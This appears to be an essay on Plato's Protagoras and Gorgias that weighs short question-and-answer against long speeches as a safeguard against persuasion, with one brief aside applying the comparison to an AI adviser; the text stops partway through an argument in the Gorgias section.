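# Short questions and answers versus long speeches as a check on persuasion

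## Short answers, long speeches and who asks the questions

In several of Plato's dialogues, written in the fourth century BCE, his teacher Socrates declines to argue by long speeches. He asks the other person to give short answers to short questions, and he usually moves on only once they have agreed on each step. The *Protagoras* and the *Gorgias*, both named after famous professional speakers, each contain a dispute about this demand. Short exchanges may protect people who would lose the thread of a long speech, but many who accept Socrates' terms end up agreeing to things they denied at the start, so it is not clear whether the format helps them or him.

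In short question-and-answer (Greek *brachylogia*, "brief speech"), a questioner asks brief questions, an answerer replies briefly, and both agree on each step before the next. Long speech (*makrologia*) is continuous argument that the listener cannot interrupt or question. The choice between them matters most when one party argues much better than the other, since a skilled arguer can lead people to false conclusions as well as true ones. Steering means moving a listener to a conclusion by means that would work as well if the conclusion were false, such as flattery or a slanted choice of examples. Does short question-and-answer protect a listener from a stronger arguer, or does it give the stronger arguer more chances to steer?

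### Paid teachers and their displays

The professional speakers in these dialogues were sophists. The word comes from *sophia*, wisdom or expertise. During the fifth century BCE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011), Greeks began to use it for a new kind of teacher who toured the cities teaching many subjects, above all public speaking and success in life. The sophists founded no schools and shared no doctrine. Democracy made their trade possible, because a man in Athens had to persuade large meetings if he wanted influence and might have to persuade a jury if he had enemies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists (Ancient Greek)* describes how the word *aretē*, excellence, which had mostly suggested a warrior's courage and strength, came to suggest the power to sway fellow citizens in political gatherings.

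A sophist found pupils partly by giving a display speech (*epideixis*). Some displays took place at the great festivals. *Sophistic Method and Practice* (Wolfsdorf, 2015) describes others in private houses and gymnasia, where a period of questions usually followed. Sophists could repeat a good display. In Plato, the sophist Hippias of Elis says that his discourse on how young men should spend their time was a great success in Sparta, and promises to give it again in an Athenian schoolroom in two days. Listeners who wanted more paid for private lessons. Much of the teaching material was model speeches to memorise and imitate, though Wolfsdorf thinks that a teacher competing for students must also have explained why the speeches worked.

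Plato may have exaggerated the contrast between sophists, who make speeches, and Socrates, who asks questions, because he wanted to show that the Athenians were wrong to count Socrates among the sophists. In his *Introduction* to a volume of essays on the *Protagoras*, Pettersson (2017) sees good reason to doubt that Plato or his circle invented the method of short questions and answers. The sophists may have practised it already. If so, people who argued for money and reputation used the method before it became characteristic of philosophy.

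### Juries, assemblies and private talk

An Athenian trial consisted almost entirely of long speeches, as Bers and Lanni describe in *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System*. Each side spoke for a fixed time, which officials measured with a water-clock. Some private cases took less than an hour, and no trial lasted more than a day. Juries had at least 201 members, and some important cases went before 2,001. The magistrate did not stop speakers who strayed from the point, and he did not instruct the jurors in the law. The jurors voted immediately after the speeches, without formal deliberation.

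Jurors did heckle, however, and Bers and Lanni suggest that the heckling may have served justice, since a man who knew the law could let his neighbours know that the speaker was misquoting it. But a shout from one juror in several hundred does not oblige the speaker to answer or give anyone the chance to follow up.

The assembly, which decided most public business, resembled the courts in this respect. About 6,000 people probably attended a usual meeting, according to Cornell College's *Athenian Democracy in Action*, and a herald asked who wished to speak. Cammack (2019), in *Deliberation in Ancient Greek Assemblies*, argues that the Greeks thought of deliberation as the listeners' work: speakers gave advice, and the citizens weighed it inwardly and then voted. On this view a silent citizen was doing his job, but he had to do it without asking the speakers anything.

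Private discussion was freer than speaking in court. In a 1921 translation of Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates compares people who grow up in the courts with people who grow up in philosophy. The court speaker hurries because the water clock is running, keeps to the written charge because his opponent insists on it, and learns to flatter the master who judges him. The philosopher has leisure, so he can drop one argument for a better one, and he does not care whether the talk is long or short as long as it reaches the truth.

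That last remark is a reason not to treat brevity as all that matters. Irani makes the same point in *The Purpose of Rhetorical Form in Plato* about the *Gorgias*, where Socrates gives several long speeches. Irani argues that Socrates objects to speeches that aim at conviction without understanding, and has no objection in principle to long ones. This seems right about Plato, but it is of limited help to listeners, who often cannot tell which kind of speech they are hearing. An advantage of a rule about format is that even a beginner can see whether a speaker is following it.

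### Refutation by agreed steps

Suppose a father says that a good teacher is one whose pupils always enjoy the lessons. A questioner might take him through three steps:

1. Does a good trainer sometimes set exercises that his athletes dislike? Yes, he does.
2. And does a good teacher work on the mind as a good trainer works on the body? I would say so.
3. Then a good teacher will sometimes set lessons that his pupils dislike? It seems he will.

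The father has now contradicted himself, and he agreed to every step of the argument. This is an elenchus, Socrates' way of refuting people by showing that their claim conflicts with other things they have agreed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* gives two general rules for it. The answerer must reply according to his own beliefs, and he judges the outcome, even if an audience is present. In a jury trial, the crowd decides instead.

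An elenchus proves less than it may seem to the person being questioned. If the two things the father granted, about the trainer and about the likeness between trainer and teacher, together imply that his opening claim is false, then the three claims cannot all be true. But logic alone doesn't require him to give up the opening claim. He could keep his view of teaching and withdraw his agreement that trainer and teacher are alike, on the ground that minds and muscles improve in different ways.

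Brown's *Socratic Methods* reviews the long scholarly argument about this gap, which Gregory Vlastos named "the problem of the elenchus". Vlastos thought Socrates could close it because anyone who holds a false belief of the kind Socrates attacks also holds other beliefs that contradict it. On this account, Socrates has tested his own beliefs in so many conversations that they are consistent, so none of them can be false, and he uses only premises that he accepts himself. Hugh Benson replied that the elenchus was meant to show that the answerer lacks knowledge, not to establish truths, and that the only condition on a premise is that the answerer accepts it.

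Other scholars find the evidence in Socrates' conversations taken together. He has spent years seeing which claims hold up under questioning and which don't, and this gives him some inductive support for those that do, though no single refutation is a proof.

These readings differ on what provides the safeguard. If Vlastos is right, a refutation is trustworthy because of the state of Socrates' own beliefs, which the answerer cannot inspect. The inductive reading relies on a record of other conversations, most of which the answerer did not hear. On Benson's reading, the answerer's consent is the only filter on the premises, so a person who consents too easily has no protection. The elenchus is still useful, because a person who finds two of his beliefs in conflict has learned something true about himself, whoever led him to it.

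### What a listener might gain

The most modest benefit is that the listener can remember the argument. The case against the father has three steps, and he could repeat it to a neighbour the next day. After an hour's speech, a juror may remember the conclusion and a striking phrase or two but have no idea which claim the conclusion depended on. Hallvard Fossheim, whose essay Pettersson summarises, bases his reading of the *Protagoras* on this difference. He holds that listeners to a long speech can enjoy feeling that they have understood it without examining its basic components, whereas small, well-defined steps let them reflect on each inference.

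An answerer can also stop at a doubtful step. If the father rejects the likeness between teacher and trainer, the questioner has to argue for it before relying on it, or find another route. A juror who doubts the speaker's fourth sentence has to keep that doubt in mind for the rest of the speech, while the speaker goes on as if everyone had agreed.

Short questions and answers also give a listener the chance to demand a reason. Pettersson (2017), in *Dangerous Voices*, cites a passage of the *Protagoras* in which Socrates worries that long speeches deceive in the way books do, because neither leaves room for question and answer. In the strict format, however, only one side may ask questions. An answerer who wants a reason has to withhold assent until the questioner supplies one, which works only if the questioner is courteous enough to do so. Socrates sometimes argues for a premise, usually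 with a set of examples. At other times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the premise's only authority is his partner's agreement.

Finally, short questions and answers can expose a contradiction. Plato's *Sophist*, in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1921), describes how people question a man who thinks he is talking sense, collect his opinions, and set them side by side until he sees that they conflict. The speaker in the dialogue compares the treatment to a doctor's purge and calls it the greatest of purifications. Listeners can miss an inconsistency between the opening and close of a long speech, and a questioner can bring the two together. But the method mainly serves the questioner, so it protects a weaker party who is asking, or listening while somebody competent asks, rather than one whose own opinions are being examined.

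### What a questioner might exploit

The questioner picks the order and the wording. In the exchange about teaching, the questioner chose to begin with a trainer. If he had begun by asking whether a good musician pleases his audience, and then whether a teacher also performs before an audience, the father might have finished more certain of his claim. Each question in either version is fair enough on its own. The answerer judges the questions he is asked, without seeing the ones the questioner considered and left out. He also may not know where the questions are leading, so he cannot tell which of his answers will matter.

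Small concessions also add up. People often say yes to a statement that is nearly right, because an objection would seem pedantic. Suppose an argument has ten premises, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true independently of the others. A reasonable person could accept any one of them, but the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent, and with twenty premises it falls to about 36 per cent. Agreeing step by step does not reveal this drop, since nobody asks the answerer how confident he is that all the premises are true. The same arithmetic applies to long speeches, but the listener to a speech has not explicitly agreed to every premise.

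Once an answerer has agreed to something, he is under pressure to keep agreeing. Taking back an earlier answer means admitting a mistake, perhaps in front of friends, and the mistake is personal because the rules require him to say what he really believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia derives the word elenchus from a word for shame, and reports that the exercise usually ends in the partner's discomfiture. The *Sophist* presents this as healthy, saying that people who undergo the treatment grow angry with themselves and gentle towards others, and that listeners take great pleasure in watching. The listeners' pleasure could make an answerer less willing to say "I should not have granted that" when he most needs to.

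### Who is the stronger arguer?

We naturally picture the stronger arguer as the person who would otherwise be making the speech, and Hippias is an example. Plato has him go to Olympia with prepared speeches and declare himself "ready to answer whatever anyone wishes to ask me", and he boasts that nobody has yet beaten him in these contests. In the *Protagoras* he sits on a chair while people on benches around him ask about astronomy, and he explains each point in turn. Because the weaker parties ask the questions, they choose the order and wording and can return to any reply that puzzles them. But they are limited by their ignorance, since a man who knows no astronomy may notice if two of Hippias' answers contradict each other but will miss a consistent falsehood, and he may never think of a question that Hippias would struggle to answer.

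Socrates, the other case, disclaims knowledge of the subjects he discusses, but Brown argues that he could still be an expert in examination, a skill he can apply to many subjects without mastering them. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith deny that his practice meets his own standards for expertise. Either way, he has far more practice than the people he questions. Pettersson remarks that in the *Protagoras* Socrates wins a contest that he denies knowing how to play. When he asks the questions, the stronger arguer controls their sequence, and the weaker one is left with the power to refuse.

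An AI adviser can answer a person's questions, as Hippias did with his visitors, or it can question the person and build on what they concede. The same four protections and three dangers apply in both cases, but to different parties. When the stronger arguer answers, the check depends on whether the weaker party can find the questions that would expose a falsehood. When the stronger arguer asks, it depends on whether the weaker party can recognise the step to reject and is willing to reject it.

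## The quarrel over method in Plato's Protagoras

In Plato's *Protagoras* (1914, in Lamb's translation), Socrates and Protagoras, the most famous sophist of his day, quarrel over how to conduct their discussion. Protagoras excels at long speeches and Socrates at short questions and answers, so they are also arguing about who will have the advantage. Scholars disagree about whether Socrates insists on short answers because they help people to inquire or because they help him to win.

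The conversation takes place in the house of Callias, a rich Athenian with several sophists as guests. Socrates has come with Hippocrates, a young man eager to pay Protagoras for lessons, and has warned him beforehand that teaching is riskier to buy than food (314a–b in the standard numbering of Plato's text). A shopper can take food home and consult an expert before eating it, but a pupil takes teaching straight into his soul and leaves better or worse for it. Hippocrates says nothing once they are inside, but he has more at stake than any other listener.

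### After the long speech

Protagoras speaks for about eight pages (320c–328d) to show that virtue is teachable. *Protagoras' Great Speech* (2017) describes the style of the speech as a sample of the skill that his pupils hoped to acquire. Socrates says that he was spellbound for a good while and kept expecting more. Before raising his one remaining difficulty, which he calls slight, he says that Pericles or some other able speaker might give as good a speech, but that such men, like books, can neither answer a question nor ask one (328e–329b). When someone asks them even a small question, they make another long speech, like bronze vessels that go on ringing after a blow until somebody lays a hand on them.

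These comparisons describe different failings. A reader gets no reply from a book, while the orator replies at such length that the questioner forgets what he asked. In both cases, the listener cannot find out how the speaker would defend the part that puzzles him, though this does not make the original speech false.

Pettersson thinks the length of Protagoras' speech hid an inconsistency. Protagoras has to please a democratic city by saying that every citizen shares in virtue, but he can sell lessons only if he says that some people are better at it than others. The charge seems too strong, because the speech contains a reply to it. Protagoras says that everyone in Athens teaches virtue the way everyone teaches Greek, and that a man who does it a little better than the rest is worth his fee (327e–328b). But a listener who doubted this could not say so during the speech, and Socrates asks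 about something else when his turn comes.

### Taking away the "if"

Socrates asks whether justice, holiness, wisdom and the rest are distinct parts of virtue, like the eyes and ears of a face, or names for one thing. Protagoras says they are distinct and unlike one another. Socrates then asks whether holiness is just, or whether it is "not just, and therefore unjust" (331a). The question wrongly assumes that whatever is not just is unjust, but a stone is neither. Protagoras doesn't point this out. He says that the matter is not so simple and that there is some distinction to make, but then agrees to assume, if Socrates likes, that justice is holy and holiness just (331c).

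Socrates refuses Protagoras's offer to grant the point for the sake of argument. He says he wants to test "you and me together", and that they will test the statement best if they take away the "if" (331c–d). A man who cared only about winning would have accepted the concession. Requiring an answerer to say what he believes also keeps him from agreeing out of politeness.

Two pages later Socrates relaxes the demand. He has argued that wisdom and temperance must be the same thing, because folly is the opposite of both and a thing has only one opposite, and Protagoras has agreed "much against his will" (333b). Socrates now asks whether a man who acts unjustly can be temperate in doing so. Protagoras would be ashamed to say yes, though many people do. Socrates offers to argue with those people instead, and says he does not mind whether the answers are Protagoras' own opinion (333c). He explains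 that he is mainly testing the argument, though he and the answerer may also be tested.

There is a decent reason for this, since some views deserve examination even if nobody in the room will admit to holding them. But if Protagoras's answers now contradict each other, that will show only that the many are confused. He can also go back to answering "Let us suppose so" and "Let us grant it" (333d), which Socrates had just refused to accept.

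### Who decides how long an answer should be

Protagoras remarks that some good things do not profit human beings. He looks harassed, and Socrates says that he went gently with him (333e). Socrates asks whether he means things that profit no human being or things that profit nothing at all. Protagoras replies that some things are useless to people but good for horses, cattle or trees. Dung helps the roots of a plant but ruins its young shoots. Oil is bad for plants and animal hair but good for human hair and skin, though doctors tell the sick to eat very little of it (334a–c). The company applauds his answer.

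The answer runs to about 240 words in Lamb's English and takes less than two minutes to read aloud. It is also relevant, because it explains that a thing can be good for one creature, or one part of a creature, and bad for another. Socrates disputes none of it. He says that he is forgetful and loses the subject when anyone speaks at length, and he asks Protagoras to shorten his answers, just as he would speak louder to someone hard of hearing (334c–d). Nobody returns to the argument that this request interrupted.

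Protagoras asks whether his answers should be as long as he thinks right or as long as Socrates thinks right. Socrates says only that Protagoras is famous for speaking both at length and briefly, and should speak briefly now. Protagoras replies that he has fought many contests of speech, and that he would never have made a name among the Greeks if he had argued in the way his opponents demanded (335a). He plainly regards the conversation as a contest, which reflects poorly on him as an inquirer, but he is right that letting an opponent choose the format may decide who wins.

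Socrates gets up to leave, pleading an appointment, and Callias catches hold of his cloak. Socrates says that asking him to match Protagoras is like asking him to keep pace with Criso, a champion runner. He cannot speed up, but Criso can slow down (335e–336a). The comparison is fair only if Protagoras is better at both kinds of speaking. If he is worse at short answers, Socrates is asking him to compete at a disadvantage. Callias thinks that if Socrates may insist on his own style, Protagoras may do the same (336b). Alcibiades, who takes Socrates' side, replies that Socrates has admitted he is worse at long speeches, so the matter will end if Protagoras admits he is worse at argument. Otherwise Protagoras should answer questions, and stop drawing out each reply until most of the hearers have forgotten the point (336b–d).

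Prodicus, another sophist, begs them to dispute as friends instead of wrangling as enemies. Hippias proposes speeches of middle length, overseen by an umpire, and the company applauds this too (337a–338b). Socrates objects that an inferior umpire should not oversee his betters, that an equal would be superfluous, and that nobody is wiser than Protagoras (338b–c). The argument is weak, since limiting the length of a speech takes no great wisdom, and the Athenian courts did it with a water-clock. Socrates suggests that they take turns. Protagoras will ask questions until he is satisfied, Socrates will show him how a person ought to answer, and then they will change places, with everyone present supervising (338c–e).

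Socrates gives up an advantage by letting Protagoras ask first, since the questioner chooses the order and wording of the questions. However, both rounds consist of short questions and answers, so Protagoras gets neither the long speeches he prefers nor the medium-length ones Hippias proposed. He agrees very reluctantly, because everyone present wants him to.

### Protagoras asks the questions

Protagoras uses three or four short questions about a poem of his own choosing to catch Socrates in an apparent contradiction, as Socrates usually does to other people. He picks an ode by the poet Simonides and gets Socrates to say that he knows it well, that it is finely composed, and that no poem is finely composed if the poet contradicts himself. He then quotes one passage in which Simonides says that it is hard for a man to become truly good, and another in which Simonides rebukes the sage Pittacus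 for saying that it is hard to be good (339a–d). The audience cheers. Socrates says that he felt as if a skilled boxer had hit him, and that he turned to Prodicus for help to gain time.

Socrates tries the idea that becoming good differs from being good, and Protagoras objects to what follows from it. Socrates then offers to explain the whole ode. Protagoras tells him to do as he pleases, and the others urge him on. The explanation (342a–347a) fills five pages, while the answer from Protagoras that Socrates had said was too long to remember filled about half a page. Moore, in *Spartan philosophy and Sage wisdom in Plato's Protagoras*, places the explanation among the longest uninterrupted speeches that any author gives to Socrates. It begins by praising the Spartans as secret philosophers who speak in brief, deadly remarks.

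The speech also casts doubt on Socrates' honesty as a reader. Simonides wrote that he praises everyone who willingly does nothing base. Socrates takes "willingly" to modify "praises", arguing that no wise man believes that anyone does wrong willingly (345d–e), which is Socrates' own doctrine. Pettersson finds broad agreement among scholars that Socrates is imposing his views on the poem.

Socrates then says that they should stop talking about poetry (347c–348a). He compares people who discuss poems at a party to drinkers who hire flute-girls because they have no conversation of their own. Guests disagree about what a poet meant, he says, and cannot settle it because the poet is not there to question. This extends the complaint about books, and it goes too far. A few minutes earlier Prodicus had suggested that by "hard" Simonides meant "bad". Socrates refuted him from the next line, where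 the poet says that God alone has the privilege of being good, which would be an odd thing to say if he thought it bad to be good (341c–e). A careful reader can test a claim about one part of a text against another part, but cannot ask the poet to choose between two readings that both fit the words.

### Socrates' memory

Alcibiades says that Socrates is joking about being forgetful (336d), and Plato arranges the dialogue to show that he is right. Socrates narrates all of it, including Protagoras' eight-page speech, to a friend he meets just after leaving Callias' house (310a). That he has time to sit down and tell the story also casts doubt on the appointment he gave as his reason for leaving. Pettersson calls the plea of forgetfulness a trick, and counts eight long speeches by Socrates in the dialogue and five by all the other speakers combined.

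The memory argument could still be sound even if Socrates could recite every word, because in Alcibiades' version the people who forget are the hearers, and short answers could be justified for their sake. But by speaking of his own weakness, Socrates avoided having to show that anybody else was lost. The company had just applauded Protagoras' answer and might have told him that they were following well.

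Cicero, the Roman statesman and philosopher, restated the argument in the first century BCE without claiming, as Socrates had, to be forgetful. In Book II of *De finibus*, a work about the highest good, he responds to a long speech in favour of pleasure by Torquatus, a follower of Epicurus. He says he enjoyed the speech but thinks it better to stop at each point, find out what each person admits and denies, and draw conclusions from that. He compares an unbroken speech to a mountain stream in flood, which carries along all sorts of material that the listener can't take hold of (2.1–3). This case is stronger than Socrates' because even a listener who remembered every sentence would not know which ones the speaker would give up under pressure.

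Cicero also describes what happens when answerers stop speaking for themselves. The philosopher Arcesilas had required his listeners to state their own opinions and defend them. By Cicero's day a student would announce that pleasure was the highest good, without believing it, and then sit silent to hear the teacher argue against it. Cicero praises Torquatus for giving his reasons, then asks him whether a man who is not thirsty but mixes a drink for someone else feels the same pleasure as the thirsty man who drinks it. Torquatus calls for an end to question and answer, which he says was bound to turn into quibbling, and Cicero agrees to make a speech instead. Torquatus had said from the start that he preferred continuous speeches, but he calls a halt when any reply would be awkward. People in difficulty under questioning have a reason to find fault with the method, so it is hard to tell a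 fair complaint from an evasion.

### The courageous and the confident

Back at Callias' house, Protagoras does not want to answer questions again. Alcibiades says Protagoras is behaving badly, Callias and the others plead with him, and he gives in out of shame (348b–c). Socrates tells him he may change any of his earlier answers (349c). Protagoras now says that four of the virtues are fairly alike but that courage is very different, since many people are ignorant and unjust and yet extremely brave (349d).

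Fossheim, in *Method and soul-shaping in the Protagoras*, gives the most favourable account of Socrates' method in these exchanges. He thinks the small steps themselves guard against the danger Socrates described to Hippocrates, that of taking in a doctrine without examining it. He grants that the questions are often leading, but thinks an audience makes the answerer more careful. The exchange that follows supports him better than any other passage in the dialogue.

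Socrates obtains three admissions (349e–350b), in which Lamb's word "bold" means much the same as "confident":

1. Courageous people are confident.
2. People with the relevant knowledge, such as trained divers and horsemen, are more confident than people without it.
3. Some people without any knowledge are also very confident, but they are out of their minds and not courageous.

Socrates concludes that the wisest people are the most confident and therefore the most courageous, so wisdom is courage (350c). For this he needs confident people to be courageous, or at least the ones with knowledge. Protagoras had granted only that courageous people are confident, which does not imply that confident people are courageous. A trained diver may go down a well with complete confidence because he knows he is in no danger, and so he needs no courage.

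Protagoras sees the mistake at once. He says that Socrates asked him whether the courageous are confident, and he agreed, but nobody asked him whether the confident are courageous. If anyone had, he would have said "Not all" (350c–d). He could object so precisely because Socrates had put the claims to him one at a time, which let him compare the question he had answered with the use Socrates made of his answer. However, just before the conclusion, Socrates asks Protagoras whether by courageous men he means "the same as bold men", in Lamb's translation, and Protagoras says that he does (350b–c). On its own, this answer would give Socrates what he needs. But Protagoras had just said that some confident people are mad and not courageous, so he cannot have meant that all confident people are courageous.

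Protagoras then explains the error with a parallel. Strong people are powerful, and people who learn to wrestle become more powerful, but it does not follow that wisdom is strength. Power can come from knowledge, madness or rage, whereas strength comes from a person's constitution and the right nurture of the body. In the same way, confidence can come from skill, rage or madness, whereas courage comes from the constitution and nurture of the soul (350d–351b). The explanation takes about 300 words in Lamb's English, longer than the answer on good things that had led Socrates to threaten to leave. A bare "no" would have stopped the argument, but the hearers would not have known whether Protagoras had found a flaw or was being stubborn. This time Socrates does not complain about the length, but he does not acknowledge the mistake either, and he changes the subject.

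Scholars disagree about whether Socrates made it on purpose. Pettersson believes that he was trying to deceive Protagoras, who caught him. Klosko (2021), in *What Socrates Says, and Does Not Say*, notes that several of Socrates' refutations appear to contain obvious fallacies, and opposes scholars who maintain that he would never knowingly argue badly. Those scholars tend to repair his arguments by supplying unstated premises. Klosko objects that a reading should not go beyond what the person answering could have understood, because Socrates was speaking to him and needed his sincere agreement. If this is right, the repairs don't help the answerer, because he never had the chance to reject the added premises.

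Protagoras was also an unusually strong answerer. He had competed in verbal contests all his life and had the kind of skill that Aristotle later advised answerers on. Even so, earlier the same day he had missed Socrates' shift from "not just" to "unjust".

### The second attempt

Socrates starts again by asking whether things are good in so far as they are pleasant. Protagoras will not give a simple answer. He says it is safer, both for this conversation and for the rest of his life, to hold that some pleasant things are not good and some painful things are not bad (351c–d). This is about as good an answer as he could give, yet by 358a he has agreed, along with Hippias and Prodicus, that the pleasant is good and the painful bad. He never explains why he dropped his reservation.

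In between, Socrates questions an imaginary crowd. Most people say that a man can know what is best and fail to do it because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates asks what such people mean by calling a pleasure bad, and Protagoras, who thinks little of the opinions of the many, answers for them. They would say that overeating is bad because it leads to illness and pain later, and that surgery is good because it leads to health and relief. They could name no standard other than pleasure and pain (353c–354e). Socrates invites them to retract if they can think of another (354e–355a), but they are not there to answer. At the end he asks the three sophists whether what he has said is true, and all of them think it "absolutely true", so Protagoras, after several pages of answering for others, accepts the result for himself in a single reply.

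Fossheim thinks that nobody in the dialogue is comfortable with this theory of pleasure, and that their hesitation is a sign that the defence is working. Protagoras does hesitate at the start and again at the end, but not when he agrees, which is when hesitating would have helped him most.

Socrates then argues that going to war is honourable, therefore good, and therefore pleasant. He asks whether cowards knowingly refuse what is better and pleasanter, and Protagoras answers that if the two of them admit that, they will undo their previous admissions (360a). Protagoras is now checking only whether the claim fits what he has already said, not whether it is true. As Pettersson points out, he might have objected that nobody has shown that running away from a battle brings more pain than staying, and that a deserter might well enjoy a longer and pleasanter life. He doesn't raise this objection,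 although it is no harder to see than the mistake he caught before.

Socrates concludes that cowardice is ignorance of what is dreadful and courage is knowledge of it. Protagoras nods, then nods very reluctantly, then says nothing. When Socrates asks why, Protagoras tells him to finish by himself (360d), much as Callicles withdraws in the *Gorgias*. Socrates asks one more question, whether Protagoras still thinks that some people are very ignorant and yet very courageous. Protagoras replies that he will oblige him and call this impossible "by what we have admitted" (360e). So at the end of the refutation Socrates accepts the kind of conditional agreement that he rejected at 331c.

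Pettersson reports Michael Frede's view that Socrates was so practised at this kind of questioning that he could have refuted any thesis, including ones he believed. If so, we learn little about courage from Protagoras' defeat. Moore is less troubled by the competitive side of the conversation, and argues that testing and even baffling people can be philosophical as long as they are sincerely engaged and benefit from it. That may be true of the conversation as a whole, but at 351b a sincere inquirer would have stopped to say that Protagoras was right.

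At the end of the dialogue, Socrates imagines the discussion mocking both him and Protagoras (361a–c). He began by denying that virtue can be taught but now argues that it is all knowledge, which would make it teachable if anything is. Protagoras began by saying that he could teach it and now seems eager to show that it is almost anything but knowledge. If Socrates was steering the discussion, he also steered it away from his own opening position. He says they should have settled what virtue is before asking whether it can be taught, and he would like to begin again. Protagoras praises his zeal, predicts that he will become famous for wisdom, and says it is time to turn to something else (361d–362a).

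## Three interlocutors in Plato's Gorgias

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates questions three defenders of rhetoric, the art of persuasive speaking. Gorgias is a celebrated speaker visiting Athens, Polus is a younger teacher of rhetoric, and Callicles, their host, is a rising Athenian politician. Socrates is the best of the four at short questions and answers, and he asks nearly all the questions. He leads each of the others to contradict himself, but none of them shows much sign of changing his mind.

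### The rules

Gorgias has just given a display speech and invited everyone in the house to ask him anything. He says nobody has asked him a new question for many years (448a). When someone asks what his art is, Polus answers for him and praises it as the noblest of all. Socrates objects that Polus has said what the art is like, not what it is. He asks Gorgias to continue by question and answer and save longer speeches for another occasion (449b–c). Gorgias warns that some answers have to be long, but he promises to be as brief as he can and boasts that nobody can be briefer. He then answers "Yes" and "It is", and Socrates congratulates him on his brevity (449d). Protagoras saw that he might lose by accepting his opponent's format, but Gorgias treats it as another chance to show off. One-word answers give him little protection because they leave him no room to qualify what he says.

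Polus is less willing, and asks whether he can't speak for as long as he likes. Socrates agrees that it would be hard on a visitor to lose his freedom of speech in Athens, of all places. But it would also be hard on Socrates if he had to stay and listen while Polus made a long speech and refused to answer questions (461d–462a). This is a better argument than his plea of forgetfulness in the *Protagoras*, because it applies to any listener. Socrates also lets Polus take back any earlier statement he likes and choose whether to ask or answer.

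Controlling the order and wording of the questions helps only someone who knows how to use that control. Polus chooses to ask, but gains little from it. He asks whether rhetoric is a fine thing before Socrates has said what he thinks it is, and Socrates has to tell him what to ask next (462c–d). He soon goes back to answering (467c).

### Belief and teaching

Gorgias says that rhetoric is the power to persuade juries, councils and assemblies. Socrates replies that orators are not the only people who persuade, since a man who teaches arithmetic also persuades his pupils. He gets Gorgias to distinguish persuasion that produces knowledge from persuasion that produces only belief, which can be false (453d–455a). Gorgias agrees that rhetoric in the courts produces only belief. Socrates adds that nobody could teach so many people about such important matters in a short time.

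Socrates' distinction between producing belief and teaching is close to the one between steering people and arguing honestly with them. An orator who produces only belief can persuade people of a falsehood as easily as a truth, while a teacher, as Socrates defines teaching, cannot. But a juror who gets a false belief from a good speech will probably say that he learned something. The distinction also doesn't show that questions teach and speeches do not, because Socrates' reason for denying that orators teach juries is that the crowd is large and the time is short.

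Gorgias also supports his case with a good example. He has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to see patients who refused medicine or surgery, and has talked them into it (456b). They learned no medicine from him, but were presumably better off for being persuaded. Socrates replies that the orator persuades only the ignorant and need not know the truth himself (459a–c). He is right, but this hardly shows that the patients should have refused surgery until they understood it. They were safe because a doctor had chosen the treatment, though they could not have told from Gorgias' speech whether the doctor had chosen well.

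### Gorgias and the pupil who does wrong

Gorgias says that if a trained boxer hits his father, we should blame the boxer and not his trainer, and that the same goes for teachers of rhetoric (456d–457c). Socrates thinks this conflicts with something Gorgias said earlier, but before explaining why, he asks whether Gorgias is the sort of man who is glad to be refuted. Gorgias says he is, then wonders whether the audience might be tired. When the audience cheers for more, Gorgias says it would be a disgrace to refuse after promising to answer all comers (458b–e).

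Socrates asks whether a pupil must know what is just before he comes to Gorgias, or will learn it from him, or will learn only how to seem to know it. Gorgias supposes that a pupil who does not know will have to learn this from him as well (460a). Socrates builds the refutation on that reply:

1. Everyone whom Gorgias trains knows what is just, either beforehand or because Gorgias taught him.
2. A man who has learned carpentry is a carpenter, and a man who has learned medicine is a doctor, so a man who has learned what is just is a just man.
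3. A just man never wants to do wrong.
4. So nobody whom Gorgias trains will ever use rhetoric to do wrong.

This contradicts what Gorgias said about the boxer. The second step is the weakest, because a man can know exactly how much he owes his brother and still keep the money. Gorgias accepts this step with "To be sure", and Polus does not attack it either when he interrupts to protest. Polus complains that Gorgias was ashamed to say he could not teach justice. Nobody would admit that, he says, and it is boorish to lead a discussion to such a point (461b–c).

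He has a case, because Gorgias was a foreigner who had just been talking about cities that banish teachers of rhetoric, and Socrates had told him that several young men in the room might want to become his pupils (455c–d). Gorgias could hardly say in front of them that he taught people to speak and that how they used the skill was their own affair. But Socrates had also said that these young men were too shy to question Gorgias, and that he was asking on their behalf. They were the weaker party and had the most at stake, and the exchange probably helped them. Even if they missed the flaw in the second step, they heard how vague Gorgias became when asked whether his lessons included justice.

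### One witness

Polus believes that a man can do great wrong and be happy, and gives the example of Archelaus, the ruler of Macedonia. Archelaus got his uncle and cousin drunk, carried them off in a wagon and killed them. He then threw his seven-year-old brother, the rightful heir, into a well, and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose (471a–c). Polus is sure that the Athenians would all gladly change places with Archelaus.

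Socrates replies that Polus is trying to refute him as people do in the law courts, where one side calls many respectable witnesses and the other has one or none. He says this is worthless for finding the truth, since many respectable people may testify falsely against one man. He grants that nearly everyone in Athens would side with Polus, but says that neither of them will have achieved anything worth mentioning unless he makes the other his one witness (471e–472c). When Polus laughs and tells him to ask the others present, Socrates says that he is no good at counting votes. The year before, people laughed at him in the council because he did not know how to put a question to the vote. He knows how to take the vote of the man he is talking to, and does not speak to the many at all (473e–474b).

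Hundreds of jurors who had missed a flaw in a speech could outvote the one who spotted it, but when Socrates questions Polus, only Polus has a vote. However, Socrates also says that Polus and everyone else already believe that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, while Polus denies that he or anyone else believes this (474b). If a "yes" counts as testimony and a "no" only shows that the witness has not yet noticed what he believes, then the witness can testify for only one side. Still, Socrates never dismisses a particular answer on these grounds, and he keeps asking until Polus says yes.

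### Is doing wrong worse than suffering it?

Polus begins carefully. He says that suffering wrong is worse but doing wrong is more shameful, and he denies that whatever is more shameful must be worse (474c–d). That closes the shortest route to Socrates' conclusion, so Socrates takes a longer one through beauty. The Greek word for "beautiful" also means "admirable", and its opposite means both "ugly" and "shameful". Socrates suggests that we call a body beautiful because it is useful or because it pleases the people who look at it. He says much the same about colours, music, laws and knowledge. Polus approves of this account, and agrees that ugly or shameful things must then be painful or harmful (474d–475b). The argument runs as follows:

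1. Doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
2. If one thing is more shameful than another, it is more painful, or more harmful, or both.
3. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it.
4. So doing wrong is more harmful than suffering it.
5. Nobody would choose what is more harmful and more shameful over what is less so.
6. So nobody would rather do wrong than suffer it.

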